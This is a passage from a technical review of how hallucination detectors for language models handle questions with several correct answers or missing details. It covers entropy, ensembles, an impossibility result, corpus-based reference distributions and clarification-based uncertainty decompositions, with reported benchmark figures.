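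Gaps in the answer key could matter a good deal, because only 44 of GPT-4.1's answers to multi-answer questions were marked wrong. If some of those were in fact correct, a detector that trusted them would score lower even though its judgment was right. This might also help explain why stated confidence did so badly here, although it lost little in MACE. The study does not test for such gaps, so the losses it reports for the two larger models may be somewhat too high.

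### Underspecified questions get scores that are too low

Multi-answer questions make detectors too uncertain about right answers, while underspecified questions have the opposite effect. Models usually kept to one interpretation of an underspecified question, so their samples agreed and their answers received lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers did.

*Why Don't You Know?* counts any definite answer to an underspecified question as wrong, even if the model correctly guesses what the user meant, because the model should have asked for clarification. Llama 3.1 8B asked on 3.5% of these questions, Qwen 2.5 14B asked on 0.7%, and the other three models never asked. The researchers say they did not tell the models whether to ask, but their prompt told the models to provide only the answer, in one sentence. That probably discouraged questions, so the rates are weak evidence of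 what the models would do in an ordinary conversation.

Stated confidence gave mixed results on the set that combines single-answer and underspecified questions. It was the best of the 16 methods for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B, with a PRR of about 0.53 on each. For GPT-4.1, its PRR fell from 0.855 on single-answer questions to 0.305 on the combined set, so the model was evidently confident about questions it could not have understood fully.

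Yang and colleagues had already noticed that a model's answers vary less when a question is ambiguous than when it has several clear answers. They tested Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA and on their own multi-answer questions, and measured its confidence by the probability of its top token. AUROC was 0.02 lower on ambiguous questions than on single-answer ones, and 0.12 lower on clear multi-answer questions. Even when they told the model that a question had several answers, it tended to answer only one reading of it. For example, when asked for Africa's largest religion, it gave two answers that both meant Christianity.

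Together, these results rule out lowering all uncertainty scores as a fix. Doing so would remove some false flags on multi-answer questions, but it would also let through more answers to questions that the model should have asked the user to clarify.

### Why an earlier study found less damage

Yang and colleagues were among the first to test detectors on clear questions with several answers, and their conclusions were more optimistic. Of their 2,042 questions, 642 test general knowledge, 400 test mathematics, and 1,000 ask which of several yes-or-no questions have the answer yes. They found that entropy and consistency could still predict which responses were correct. On general knowledge, the average AUROC of entropy fell from 0.75 on single-answer questions to 0.68 on multi-answer ones, while the average for consistency fell only from 0.81 to 0.79.

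But the prompt told these models that the question had several answers and asked them to list them all, as in a question about the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. A model that knows all three judges will name Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden on every run, so its samples agree. If the prompt asked for just one judge, the same model might name each of them a third of the time. Asking for the full list gives the question a single correct answer, the list itself.

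Yang and colleagues computed entropy over the possible first tokens of each item in the list, rather than over meaning classes. Correct answers still split the probability, because any of the judges could come first. This may be why entropy lost more than consistency.

Two other findings support this interpretation. As the number of correct answers rose, the probability of the top token fell, but the combined probability of the top five tokens stayed about the same, as one would expect if the probability moved from one correct answer to others. The researchers also asked Llama 3 8B to put the most probable and common answers first, which narrows the choice of which correct answer to give first. On 50 questions with more than ten answers each, the AUROC of entropy rose from 0.60 to 0.79.

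The grading for consistency was also lenient. Yang and colleagues graded each item separately for entropy, but consistency produces one score for the whole response. Because very few lists were entirely correct, they counted a response as correct if its *precision*, the share of listed items that are correct, was above 0.5. A list with two real judges and one invented one therefore passed, and the detector did not have to flag the invented name.

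*Why Don't You Know?* reuses the general-knowledge questions but asks for only one answer, so it offers a rough check on how much the list format matters. The AUROC of consistency fell by an average of 0.06, about three times the loss that Yang and colleagues found. But the three smaller models lost only 0.02 on average, the same as in the earlier study, which relied mostly on small or weak models. The list format and the weaker models probably both contributed to the smaller loss in that study. The AUROC for GPT-4, its strongest model, fell by just 0.015 when GPT-4 listed all the answers, compared with 0.07 for GPT-4.1 and 0.19 for Llama 3.3 70B when they had to name one.

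The average for consistency also combines opposite changes in different models. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B and fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for Qwen 1.5 7B. The single-answer and multi-answer sets contained different questions rather than two versions of the same ones, so differences in difficulty may account for some of these changes.

### Results on newer models

Most of the evidence comes from old models. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The newest models in the MACE experiments are Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. None of these is a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering.

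The most recent results are for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, two reasoning models that the researchers behind *Why Don't You Know?* tested separately. Neither reveals its token probabilities, so the researchers could use only five methods, which work from the text of the answers or from the model's stated confidence. All five did worse on multi-answer questions. These are the PRRs for three of them:

| Method | GPT-5.4, single → multi | GPT-5.6, single → multi |
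|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between samples | 0.690 → 0.269 | 0.623 → 0.180 |
| Number of meaning classes | 0.441 → 0.182 | 0.340 → −0.029 |
| Stated confidence | 0.625 → 0.475 | 0.478 → 0.209 |

For GPT-5.6, counting the meaning classes was slightly worse than rejecting answers at random. Stated confidence held up best for GPT-5.4, whereas it collapsed for Llama 3.3 70B and lost more than half its value for GPT-5.6. The researchers do not report how many questions either model got wrong. If the models made as few errors as GPT-4.1, a handful of answers could change these figures noticeably. However, agreement between samples fell by a large amount in both models, which matches the results for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. None of the three studies covers the newer models released since.

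## Why the spread of answers cannot by itself reveal ignorance

In the painkiller examples, the headache and Aleve questions had identical answer distributions, although the model's top answer was right for one and wrong for the other. Tomov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity exists for every answer distribution, so no formula that takes only the distribution as input can reliably distinguish ignorance from legitimate variety. They also explain why such formulas work well when only one answer is correct.

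The proof compares the model's answer distribution, p, with a *reference distribution* over the correct answers, p*. If a question has only one correct answer, p* gives it a probability of 1, and if there are several, p* divides the probability among them. The right proportions are hard to determine, and how to interpret the paper's experiment depends on them.

### Splitting the error in two

Imagine drawing answers at random from p* and looking up the probability that the model gives each one. The negative logarithm of that probability is small for answers the model often gives and large for answers it rarely gives. Its average over many draws is the *cross-entropy*:

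CE(p*, p) = −(p₁* log p₁ + p₂* log p₂ + …)

Tomov and colleagues use the cross-entropy as the total uncertainty. It always splits into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*), the entropy of the reference distribution, is the aleatoric part. It does not depend on the model, and it is zero when only one answer is correct. KL(p*‖p), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the epistemic part:

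KL(p*‖p) = p₁* log(p₁*/p₁) + p₂* log(p₂*/p₂) + …

This measures how far the model's probabilities are from the reference. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a good enough model could in principle reduce it to zero.

One of the paper's questions asks for a princess in the film *Frozen*, with reference probabilities of 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. If a model answers Elsa with probability 0.9 and Anna with 0.1, the cross-entropy is 0.83 nats, of which 0.63 is aleatoric and 0.20 epistemic. The epistemic part is positive even though both answers are correct.

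Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that measures like these each correspond to a particular task. They start from a decision and a penalty for getting it wrong, and define uncertainty as the penalty someone expects even when they make the best available choice. If the task is to guess a number and the penalty is the squared error, this gives the variance. If the task is to state a probability for every outcome and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs, it gives the entropy. The extra penalty for using p instead of p* is then the KL divergence. Naming one desert animal is a different task, and a natural penalty for it would be different too.

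### Why entropy works when one answer is correct

When only one answer is correct, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part becomes −log p(correct), where p(correct) is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The epistemic part is 0.11 when this probability is 0.9, 1.10 when it is 0.33, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

High entropy forces the epistemic term up, because when a distribution is spread out, no answer can have a high probability, including the correct one. With three meaning classes and an entropy of 0.90, for instance, the largest class can hold at most about 0.64 of the probability, so the epistemic term is at least −log 0.64, or about 0.44, whichever answer is correct. (For the Aleve question it is 1.20, because naproxen has a probability of only 0.3.) The minimum falls as the number of classes grows. With ten classes and the same entropy, one answer could have a probability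 of 0.81, and the minimum would be 0.21.

Low entropy gives no such certainty, because a model can put most of its probability on a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues show that this can't happen often if the model's average loss, the mean of −log p(correct) over all questions, is low.

Suppose a detector accepts answers when the entropy is at most 0.20. The top answer then has a probability of at least about 0.95, as in the earlier Paris example. If that answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most 0.05, so the loss on that question is at least 3.0. If the model's average loss is 0.3, the model can make such errors on at most a tenth of all questions, since any more would push the average above 0.3. If the detector accepts half of the answers, at most one in five accepted answers is wrong.

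In general, the share of accepted answers that are right is at least

1 − L / (c × s)

where L is the average loss, c is the smallest possible loss on a confident error, and s is the share of questions with low entropy. In the example this is 1 − 0.3 / (3.0 × 0.5), or 0.8. With an average loss of 1.5 it would be zero, which is no guarantee at all. The bound is therefore useful only for a model that is already good at the questions it receives. It also can't identify which of the accepted answers are wrong.

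### One distribution, two possible truths

Suppose a model's answer distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If all three answers are correct and p* has exactly these proportions, the epistemic term is zero. If only the third answer is correct, the term is −log 0.1, or 2.30. The distribution is the same in both cases, so any score computed from it alone, such as semantic entropy, the probability of the top answer, or the number of meaning classes, is also the same.

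The proof applies the same two steps to any distribution p over K classes. It first sets p* equal to p, which makes the epistemic term zero. It then puts all of p* on the model's least likely answer. That answer's probability is at most 1/K, since otherwise the K probabilities would sum to more than 1. The epistemic term is therefore at least log K, the maximum entropy for K classes.

The second of these truths has only one correct answer, so the distribution doesn't fully determine the epistemic term on single-answer questions either. For (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the term is 0.51, 1.20 or 2.30, depending on which answer is correct, so it is at least 0.51. This minimum makes entropy informative, but it disappears once several answers can be correct.

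This worst-case result shows that two very different truths are possible for the same distribution, but it doesn't show that they are equally common. If nearly all the questions a system receives have one correct answer, entropy will still be a useful guide on average.

Knowing something about p* would also help. Tomov and colleagues consider the case where the correct answers are known to be about equally probable. Low entropy, rather than high entropy, then implies a large epistemic term, because the model must be giving too little probability to some of the correct answers. But interpreting the score requires knowing which kind of question the model was asked, and the score doesn't contain that information.

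The proof covers only functions of p, so it doesn't rule out detectors that use other evidence. A detector that also takes the question as input could use a phrase like "name one of". Evidence might also come from a model's internal states, or from training the model on pairs of answers to the same question.

### Comparing several models

An older way to get more evidence is to ask a group of models, called an *ensemble*, the same question and compare their answers. If all of them give the same three drugs equal probability, the variety probably comes from the question. If each is certain of a different drug, at least some of them seem to lack knowledge that more training would supply.

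The usual measure of this disagreement is *mutual information*. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give its form for an ensemble:

mutual information = entropy of the average distribution − average entropy of the members

Many researchers take the entropy of several models' averaged prediction as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the models' individual predictions as its aleatoric part, and the difference as its epistemic part. If three models each give the same three drugs equal probability, the difference is 1.10 − 1.10, or zero. If each model is certain of a different drug, it is 1.10 − 0, or 1.10.

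When only one answer is correct, high mutual information reliably indicates a high epistemic term, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average distribution, and when that entropy is high, so is the epistemic term. Low mutual information doesn't guarantee a low epistemic term. Three badly trained models might each divide their answers evenly between insulin, cortisol and dopamine. Their distributions are identical, so their mutual information is zero, but the epistemic term is 1.10. To rule out such cases, Tomov and colleagues have to assume that the individual models are accurate on average.

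Mutual information also fails as a warning when several answers are correct. Suppose each of the three models is certain of a different diabetes drug, and all three drugs are correct and equally probable under p*. Mutual information then reaches its maximum of 1.10, but the average of the three models is exactly p*, so the ensemble's epistemic term is zero.

This counterexample has a weakness, because the term is zero only for the models' average. Each model alone gives no probability to two of the correct drugs, so its own KL divergence is infinite. People usually query a single model, so each of these models arguably has something to learn. Flagging their answers as likely hallucinations would still be a mistake, since all three drugs are correct.

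Wimmer and colleagues doubt that mutual information measures ignorance even in simpler settings. Suppose two learners face a yes-or-no question. The first considers every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 equally plausible, which is the standard way to represent knowing nothing. The second has ruled out every probability except 0 and 1, but can't tell which of them is right. Mutual information is 0.19 nats for the first learner and 0.69 for the second. The learner that knows more gets the higher score because its two remaining probabilities are as far apart as possible.

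Bickford Smith and colleagues describe mutual information as an estimate of how much a model's entropy would fall if it received unlimited data. The estimate depends on the model's own simulation of that data, which is poor when the model has been given little real data. They found that the estimate could be far off even for very simple models, where exact calculation is possible.

Disagreement between language models seems to be least useful for detecting wrong answers when one model's own answers vary a lot, which is when it is most needed for multi-answer questions. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) grouped questions by how much one model's own samples varied. When the samples varied little, disagreement with other models was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but this difference shrank when the samples varied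 a lot. A model's samples will often vary a lot when it knows many correct answers to a question.

### Counting answers in Wikipedia

Tomov and colleagues tested their theory on real questions from MAQA and AmbigQA, which they reworded to ask for exactly one answer. For p*, they used estimates of how often English Wikipedia mentions each correct answer as a fact.

The researchers divided Wikipedia into about 65 million short passages and searched for those that contained both a keyword from the question and one of the answers. A passage that mentions Steve Jobs and Apple may be about his time as chief executive rather than about who founded the company, so a language model, Gemma 3 12B, checked whether each passage supported the fact in question. The researchers dropped every question for which at least one answer had no passages, which left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

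One question asks for a component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. The search found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives a reference distribution of roughly (0.35, 0.36, 0.29).

The researchers estimated each model's answer distribution from 30 samples per question and calculated KL(p*‖p). They graded the detectors by *concordance*. Given two questions, this is the chance that the detector's score is higher for the one with the larger KL divergence. The scale is the same as for AUROC, but concordance compares degrees of epistemic uncertainty instead of right and wrong answers. For comparison, the researchers also used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with one correct answer each. These are the results for semantic entropy:

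| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Across the six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, but 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA and 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA. Mutual information, computed over the three model families, fell from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to 0.50 or 0.51 on MAQA and about 0.6 on AmbigQA. Iterative prompting and probes of the models' internal states also lost most of their advantage over guessing.

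Tomov and colleagues describe the scores as close to random, which is accurate for MAQA but a little harsh for AmbigQA. The reference distributions have an average entropy of 0.64 for AmbigQA and 1.11 for MAQA. Many AmbigQA questions have one answer that accounts for nearly all the passages, so they behave much like single-answer questions. The researchers also ran a simpler test of whether the scores could separate questions with a KL divergence above log 2 from the rest. On this test, semantic entropy for Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.93 on TriviaQA, 0.56 on MAQA and 0.75 on AmbigQA.

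The contrast grew with model size. From the 1B to the 27B version of Gemma 3, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the smallest model often has learned none of the correct answers and spreads its probability over many guesses, so high entropy and a large KL divergence still occur together. A larger model also has high entropy on some questions because it has learned several correct answers.

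Concordance also fell as the entropy of the reference distribution p* rose. For the questions with the highest entropy, many of the scores had a concordance below 0.5, which means they tended to be lower where the KL divergence was larger.

### Matching frequencies is different from being right

The experiment measured whether a model gives each correct answer as often as p* does. A model can fail at that without ever being wrong, so these results are not strong evidence that detectors can't find hallucinations on multi-answer questions.

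Suppose a model answers the fire triangle question with "heat" 98% of the time and with "fuel" and "oxygen" 1% of the time each. Its KL divergence from the Wikipedia reference is

0.35 log(0.35/0.98) + 0.36 log(0.36/0.01) + 0.29 log(0.29/0.01) ≈ 1.9

Every answer in this example is correct, yet a model would get the same value on a single-answer question if it gave the right answer only 15% of the time. Such cases are easy to produce in the experiment because the researchers assigned a probability of 0.01 to any correct answer missing from the 30 samples. A model that said "heat" all 30 times would also get about 1.9.

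Another model might give the wrong answer "smoke" 40% of the time and divide the other 60% between heat, fuel and oxygen in the same proportions as Wikipedia. Its KL divergence is −log 0.6, or 0.51. By this measure, the model that is wrong 40% of the time has much less epistemic uncertainty than the model that is never wrong.

Splitting the KL divergence once more shows why. Let V be the total probability that a model gives to correct answers, and let q be its distribution over those correct answers alone, rescaled to sum to 1. Then

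KL(p*‖p) = −log V + KL(p*‖q)

The first term depends only on how often the model is right, and the second only on how it divides its correct responses among the possible correct answers. For the model that nearly always says "heat", the first term is zero and the second is 1.9. For the model that sometimes says "smoke", the first is 0.51 and the second is zero. If a question has only one correct answer, the second term is always zero, so the KL divergence measures only how often the model is right. If it has several, a model can avoid false answers without matching the frequencies of the correct ones, or match those frequencies while still giving some false answers.

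A good hallucination detector can therefore score poorly in this experiment. Semantic entropy is 0.11 nats for the "heat" model and 1.33 nats for the "smoke" model, so a detector based on it would accept the first model's answers and flag the second's, which is what a user would want. But if the two cases were different questions in the test set, this would be a ranking error under concordance, because the "heat" case has the larger KL divergence. The scores below 0.5 for questions with many equally common answers are probably partly due to this effect.

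Results from *Why Don't You Know?* support this reading. That study also used questions adapted from MAQA, but it graded each answer as right or wrong, and semantic entropy performed far better than random rejection for its three smaller models. Tomov and colleagues tested versions of the same three models and found that semantic entropy's concordance on MAQA was barely above guessing. The comparison is rough because the two studies prepared their questions differently, but it suggests that much of the apparent collapse comes from the target used for evaluation.

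However, the impossibility result doesn't depend on matching frequencies. Even if the only goal is to catch false answers, no function of the answer distribution can distinguish the headache question from the Aleve question. The theory therefore holds for hallucination detection, although the experiment exaggerates how badly detectors do at it.

For some requests, the frequencies of the answers matter. If a user asks a model to simulate a roll of a fair die, always answering "four" is a failure, even though four is a possible result. Toney and Wails, in *Certain but not Probable?*, study scenarios where a model's token probabilities should match the theoretical probabilities of the outcomes. Frequencies also matter to a doctor who wants to know how likely each of several diagnoses is, but much less to someone who asks for the name of a desert animal.

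For that kind of request, the approach of Bickford Smith and colleagues leads to a different measure of uncertainty. If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a false one, the uncertainty is the chance that the best available answer is false. Someone who knows the full list of correct answers has no uncertainty by this measure, whether the list contains one animal or fifty.

### Are corpus counts a fair reference?

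Even for a test of frequencies, it is debatable whether Wikipedia counts are the right frequencies to use. Tomov and colleagues argue that an ideal model with unlimited training data would reproduce the distribution of that data, so p* should come from the training text. AI companies don't publish their training text, but English Wikipedia is usually part of it. The researchers also found that models had smaller KL divergences on questions whose answers appear in more passages.

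They repeated the counts on two much larger collections of text, RedPajama and the Pile. They compared the distributions using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that can't exceed 0.69 nats. The average difference between Wikipedia and RedPajama was 0.05 for MAQA and 0.07 for AmbigQA, and the researchers call the differences negligible in most cases. An average of 0.05 is not trivial, since it equals the divergence between an even split of two answers and a split of 80 to 20. But the average combines many questions with almost no difference and a few with a large one.

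The choice of corpus had little effect on the scores. For Gemma 3 12B, the concordance of semantic entropy on MAQA was 0.55 with Wikipedia, 0.55 with RedPajama and 0.53 with the Pile. On AmbigQA it was 0.66, 0.65 and 0.60. The Pile provided reference distributions for far fewer questions, only 120 from MAQA and 861 from AmbigQA. Treating the Wikipedia counts as noisy estimates instead of exact values reduced the scores further, to as low as 0.50 on MAQA and 0.56 on AmbigQA.

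These checks show that the counts are fairly stable, but not that a good model should answer in those proportions. A passage about the fire triangle will usually list all three components, so the counts come out nearly equal. If people had to name one, most might say oxygen. A model that had learned perfectly from their replies would also answer oxygen most of the time, and the experiment would record a large epistemic error. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as their training data grows.

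The counts also reflect what people like to write about. In one of the paper's examples, a search for cast members of the television western *The Big Valley*, the checking model accepted a passage for Barbara Stanwyck that describes a joke about her in the film *Airplane!*. Stanwyck was in the cast of the western, but the popularity of a joke is a poor reason for a model to name her more often than her co-stars.

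Some questions can't be settled by how often each answer appears. In the instructions for extracting keywords, one sample question asks for the legal age of marriage in the United States and lists 18, 19 and 21 as answers. The question is underspecified because the age depends on the state, and the number of passages that mention each age doesn't show where the user lives.

Instruction-tuned models make the choice of reference harder to defend. Developers train these models further to give helpful answers, not to reproduce the proportions in their original training text. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of such models fell to zero on most questions, including many with several correct answers, and that their average KL divergence was substantially higher than that of the original models. They count this as worse performance, which it would be for a user who wanted a probability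 for every answer. But a user who wanted one component of the fire triangle would lose nothing if the model always said "oxygen".

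## Deciding whether to ask for clarification or accept any valid answer

Tomov and colleagues' proof covers the answers to one fixed wording of a question. A system can also reword the question and compare the answers to each version. If adding a missing detail makes the answers agree, they varied because the question left that detail out, and the system should ask the user what they meant.

### Answering clarified versions of a question

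Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this idea into a measurement. They started from ensembles, which estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between models. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so they tried giving one model several different sets of worked examples in its prompt. This didn't distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.13 for both. They therefore kept the model fixed and varied the question.

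In their method, a language model acting as a clarifier writes several versions of the question, each of which settles one possible reading. The model under test answers every version several times. The entropy of all these answers together then splits into two parts:

entropy of the pooled answers = disagreement between versions + average entropy within a version

This is the mutual information formula for ensembles, with versions of the question in place of models. The aleatoric and epistemic terms swap places, because disagreement now points to an unclear question instead of missing knowledge.

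Suppose the question is "Who won the civil war?" and the clarifier writes three equally likely versions, about the English, American and Spanish wars. The model always answers "Parliament" to the first and "the Union" to the second. For the third, it answers "the Nationalists" half the time and "the Republicans" half the time. When the answers are pooled, Parliament and the Union each have a probability of 1/3 and the two Spanish sides each have 1/6, so the entropy is 1.33. The average entropy within a version is (0 + 0 + 0.69) / 3, or 0.23. The other 1.10 comes from differences in the answers between versions.

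"Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" needs no clarification, so a good clarifier returns it unchanged every time. If a model answers "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half, its entropy is 0.69, all of it within versions. A model that is asked which side fought for Charles I and guesses evenly between the same two names gets the same result.

| | Who won the civil war? | Name one of the two main factions | Which side fought for Charles I? |
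|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the pooled answers | 1.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Disagreement between versions | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average entropy within a version | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Clarification accounts for most of the variety in answers in the first case. But it can't distinguish the question about the factions, where every answer is correct, from the one about Charles I, where half the answers are wrong.

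The zeros also depend on the clarifier not changing clear questions. If it rewrote the second request as "Name the faction that fought for Parliament", the versions would produce different answers, and the system would ask the user an unnecessary question.

Hou and colleagues call the disagreement between versions aleatoric. They add that the spread within versions can count as epistemic only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, which is not true of questions with several correct answers.

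One experiment tested GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset whose annotators had marked some questions as ambiguous. With GPT-4 as the clarifier, disagreement between the answers to clarified versions of a question separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. Using a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as the clarifier worked nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.67.

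When the researchers used the annotators' lists of readings, the AUROC rose to 0.90. A deployed system would have no such list, and the list largely reveals which questions are ambiguous. Still, the difference suggests that performance depends heavily on how well the clarifier identifies ambiguities, such as the fact that the lowest number on the FM dial varies by country. On a second set, made of deliberately vague instructions, the ambiguities were easier to find and the AUROC was 0.81.

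### Degrees of similarity instead of meaning classes

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keep the clarified versions but measure entropy differently. Hou and colleagues sort answers into meaning classes, so two answers either match completely or not at all. The newer method, *Spectral Uncertainty*, measures how similar the answers are.

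Like Pawar and colleagues, the researchers represent each answer by a list of numbers. They then compute the similarity of every pair of answers, put the results in a square table and divide each entry by the number of answers. The *eigenvalues* of this table describe how many independent directions the answers spread over. Because they are never negative and sum to 1, the usual entropy formula applies to them and gives the *von Neumann entropy*, which comes from quantum theory.

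For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical answers give an entropy of zero and completely unrelated ones give 0.69, the same as with meaning classes. But a similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, whereas sorting the answers into meaning classes would give either zero or 0.69. This would reduce the effect of errors like treating "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. Answers with different meanings could still be scored as too similar, as with the financial summaries that differed in one company name.

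The uncertainty splits into two parts as before. Walha and colleagues give the example of asking who has won the most World Series in baseball. If the clarified question asks for a team, the model always answers the New York Yankees, and if it asks for a player, always Yogi Berra. All the uncertainty then comes from the difference in answers between the clarified versions of the question.

In their tests, with GPT-4o as the clarifier for both methods, the AUROCs for detecting ambiguity were:

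| | Phi-4, AmbigQA | Llama 4 Maverick, AmbigQA | Phi-4, vague instructions | Llama 4 Maverick, vague instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Clarification with meaning classes | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Clarification with degrees of similarity | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The improvement is large for vague instructions. On AmbigQA, it is smaller for Phi-4 and negligible for Llama 4 Maverick. The AmbigQA test used only 200 questions.

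Walha and colleagues also interpret the spread within versions as epistemic uncertainty. Neither study tests that interpretation, since neither checks the spread within versions separately. Both compare the disagreement between versions with human labels of ambiguity, and the total uncertainty with the model's mistakes.

### A third term for what the user left out

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, argue that this interpretation is wrong. A perfect model would know how likely each reading of a question is and which answers are correct for each reading. If a reading allows several answers, the model's answers to it would still vary. Both earlier methods would classify that variation as epistemic, which would wrongly imply that the model could be improved. The classification is justified only if each reading has exactly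 one answer.

Vashurin and colleagues therefore use three terms. They call the fully specified question that the user has in mind the *intent*. Let p*_z be the reference distribution once the intent z is known. The reference distribution for the question as written, p*, is the average of these, weighted by how likely each intent is. The paper's formula works for a whole family of penalties. With the logarithmic penalty, it extends the earlier split of the cross-entropy:

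CE(p*, p) = average H(p*_z) + average KL(p*_z‖p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The first term, *residual aleatoric uncertainty*, is the variety that remains once the intent is known. The second, *specification uncertainty*, would go away if the user said what they meant. Together they equal H(p*), the aleatoric part of the two-way split. The third is the epistemic term, unchanged from that split.

For the three questions about civil wars, the terms are:

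| | Who won the civil war? | Name one of the two main factions | Which side fought for Charles I? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Epistemic | 0.23 | 0 | 0.69 |

(These figures assume that the three wars are equally likely intents and that p* gives the two factions equal probability.)

If specification uncertainty is high, the system should ask the user for clarification. If epistemic uncertainty is high, a better model would help. Neither clarification nor a better model reduces the residual term, so Vashurin and colleagues conclude that abstaining is the only way to avoid that part of the risk.

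That last recommendation is wrong for questions with several correct answers, which the system should just answer. It treats the task as predicting which answer will turn up, like forecasting the roll of a die, where someone may reasonably decline to bet. But if a user asks for a desert animal and fifty are equally likely under p*, the residual term is log 50, or 3.91, even though any of the fifty would satisfy the user.

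Changing the penalty to 0 or 1 doesn't help, because in the paper's version the penalty is 1 whenever the prediction differs from the one outcome that occurs. The lowest possible risk for the desert animals is then 0.98. The risk could be zero only if the penalty were 0 for every correct answer.

### How well the estimates match their names

The true terms depend on p*, which a deployed system doesn't have. Vashurin and colleagues replace it with two approximations. A clarifier, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplies five possible intents for each question, and an ensemble of models answers the question clarified for each intent. The spread of one model's answers to one clarified question estimates the residual term, disagreement between answers to different clarified questions estimates the specification term, and disagreement between models estimates the epistemic term.

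The answers to the original question aren't enough to determine this split, because the same p* can arise from one clear question with three answers or from three readings with one answer each. The estimates therefore depend on the clarifier's accuracy. If it misses readings, the estimate of specification uncertainty is too low, and if it adds implausible ones, the estimate is too high.

The researchers used two sets of questions. CoQAR-U consists of 1,000 questions about short passages, each with a damaged copy of the passage from which they had removed the sentences that support the answer. For a damaged passage, the clarifier makes up different facts that might fill the gap. The other set contains 1,141 ambiguous and 830 clear questions from AmbigQA. These are the AUROCs for an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google:

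| Score | Underspecified inputs, CoQAR-U | Underspecified inputs, AmbigQA | Errors on clear inputs, CoQAR-U | Errors on clear inputs, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Epistemic | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Entropy without clarifications | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Specification uncertainty was the best of the four scores at detecting underspecified inputs. On the passages, it was only a little better than entropy without clarifications. The difference was larger on AmbigQA because entropy did no better than guessing there. Models usually keep to one reading of an input, so their answers may not show that it is underspecified until a clarifier provides other readings.

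An AUROC of 0.66 is still modest. A system that asked for clarification whenever this score was high would often bother users whose questions were clear. The term doesn't require an ensemble, though. For four models tested individually, its AUROC was 0.77 or 0.78 on the passages and 0.55 to 0.64 on AmbigQA.

Guessing the missing information is a poor substitute for asking the user. When the researchers removed the supporting sentences, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 87% to 34%. Averaging its answers over the five made-up completions raised accuracy only to 46%.

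### Ignorance in the "aleatoric" term

In the right half of the table, residual aleatoric uncertainty predicted errors on clear questions better than epistemic uncertainty did. This is harder to reconcile with the names of the terms. Vashurin and colleagues present this as expected, since they designed the residual term to predict errors on familiar kinds of input. But the clear AmbigQA questions each have only one answer, so their true residual term is zero. An estimate above zero must come from the model's ignorance or from measurement error, and measurement error alone would hardly predict mistakes with an AUROC of 0.81.

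Ignorance can end up in the residual term because the ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between its models. When the models all spread their guesses in the same way, like the three that divided their answers between the same hormones, they don't disagree, so the estimated epistemic term is zero and the whole spread goes into the residual term.

The five copies of Gemma 4 E2B were especially likely to have the same gaps in knowledge because they came from the same original model and the researchers fine-tuned them on the same examples in different orders. The ensemble was right on only 23% of the clear AmbigQA questions, so these shared gaps could affect many questions.

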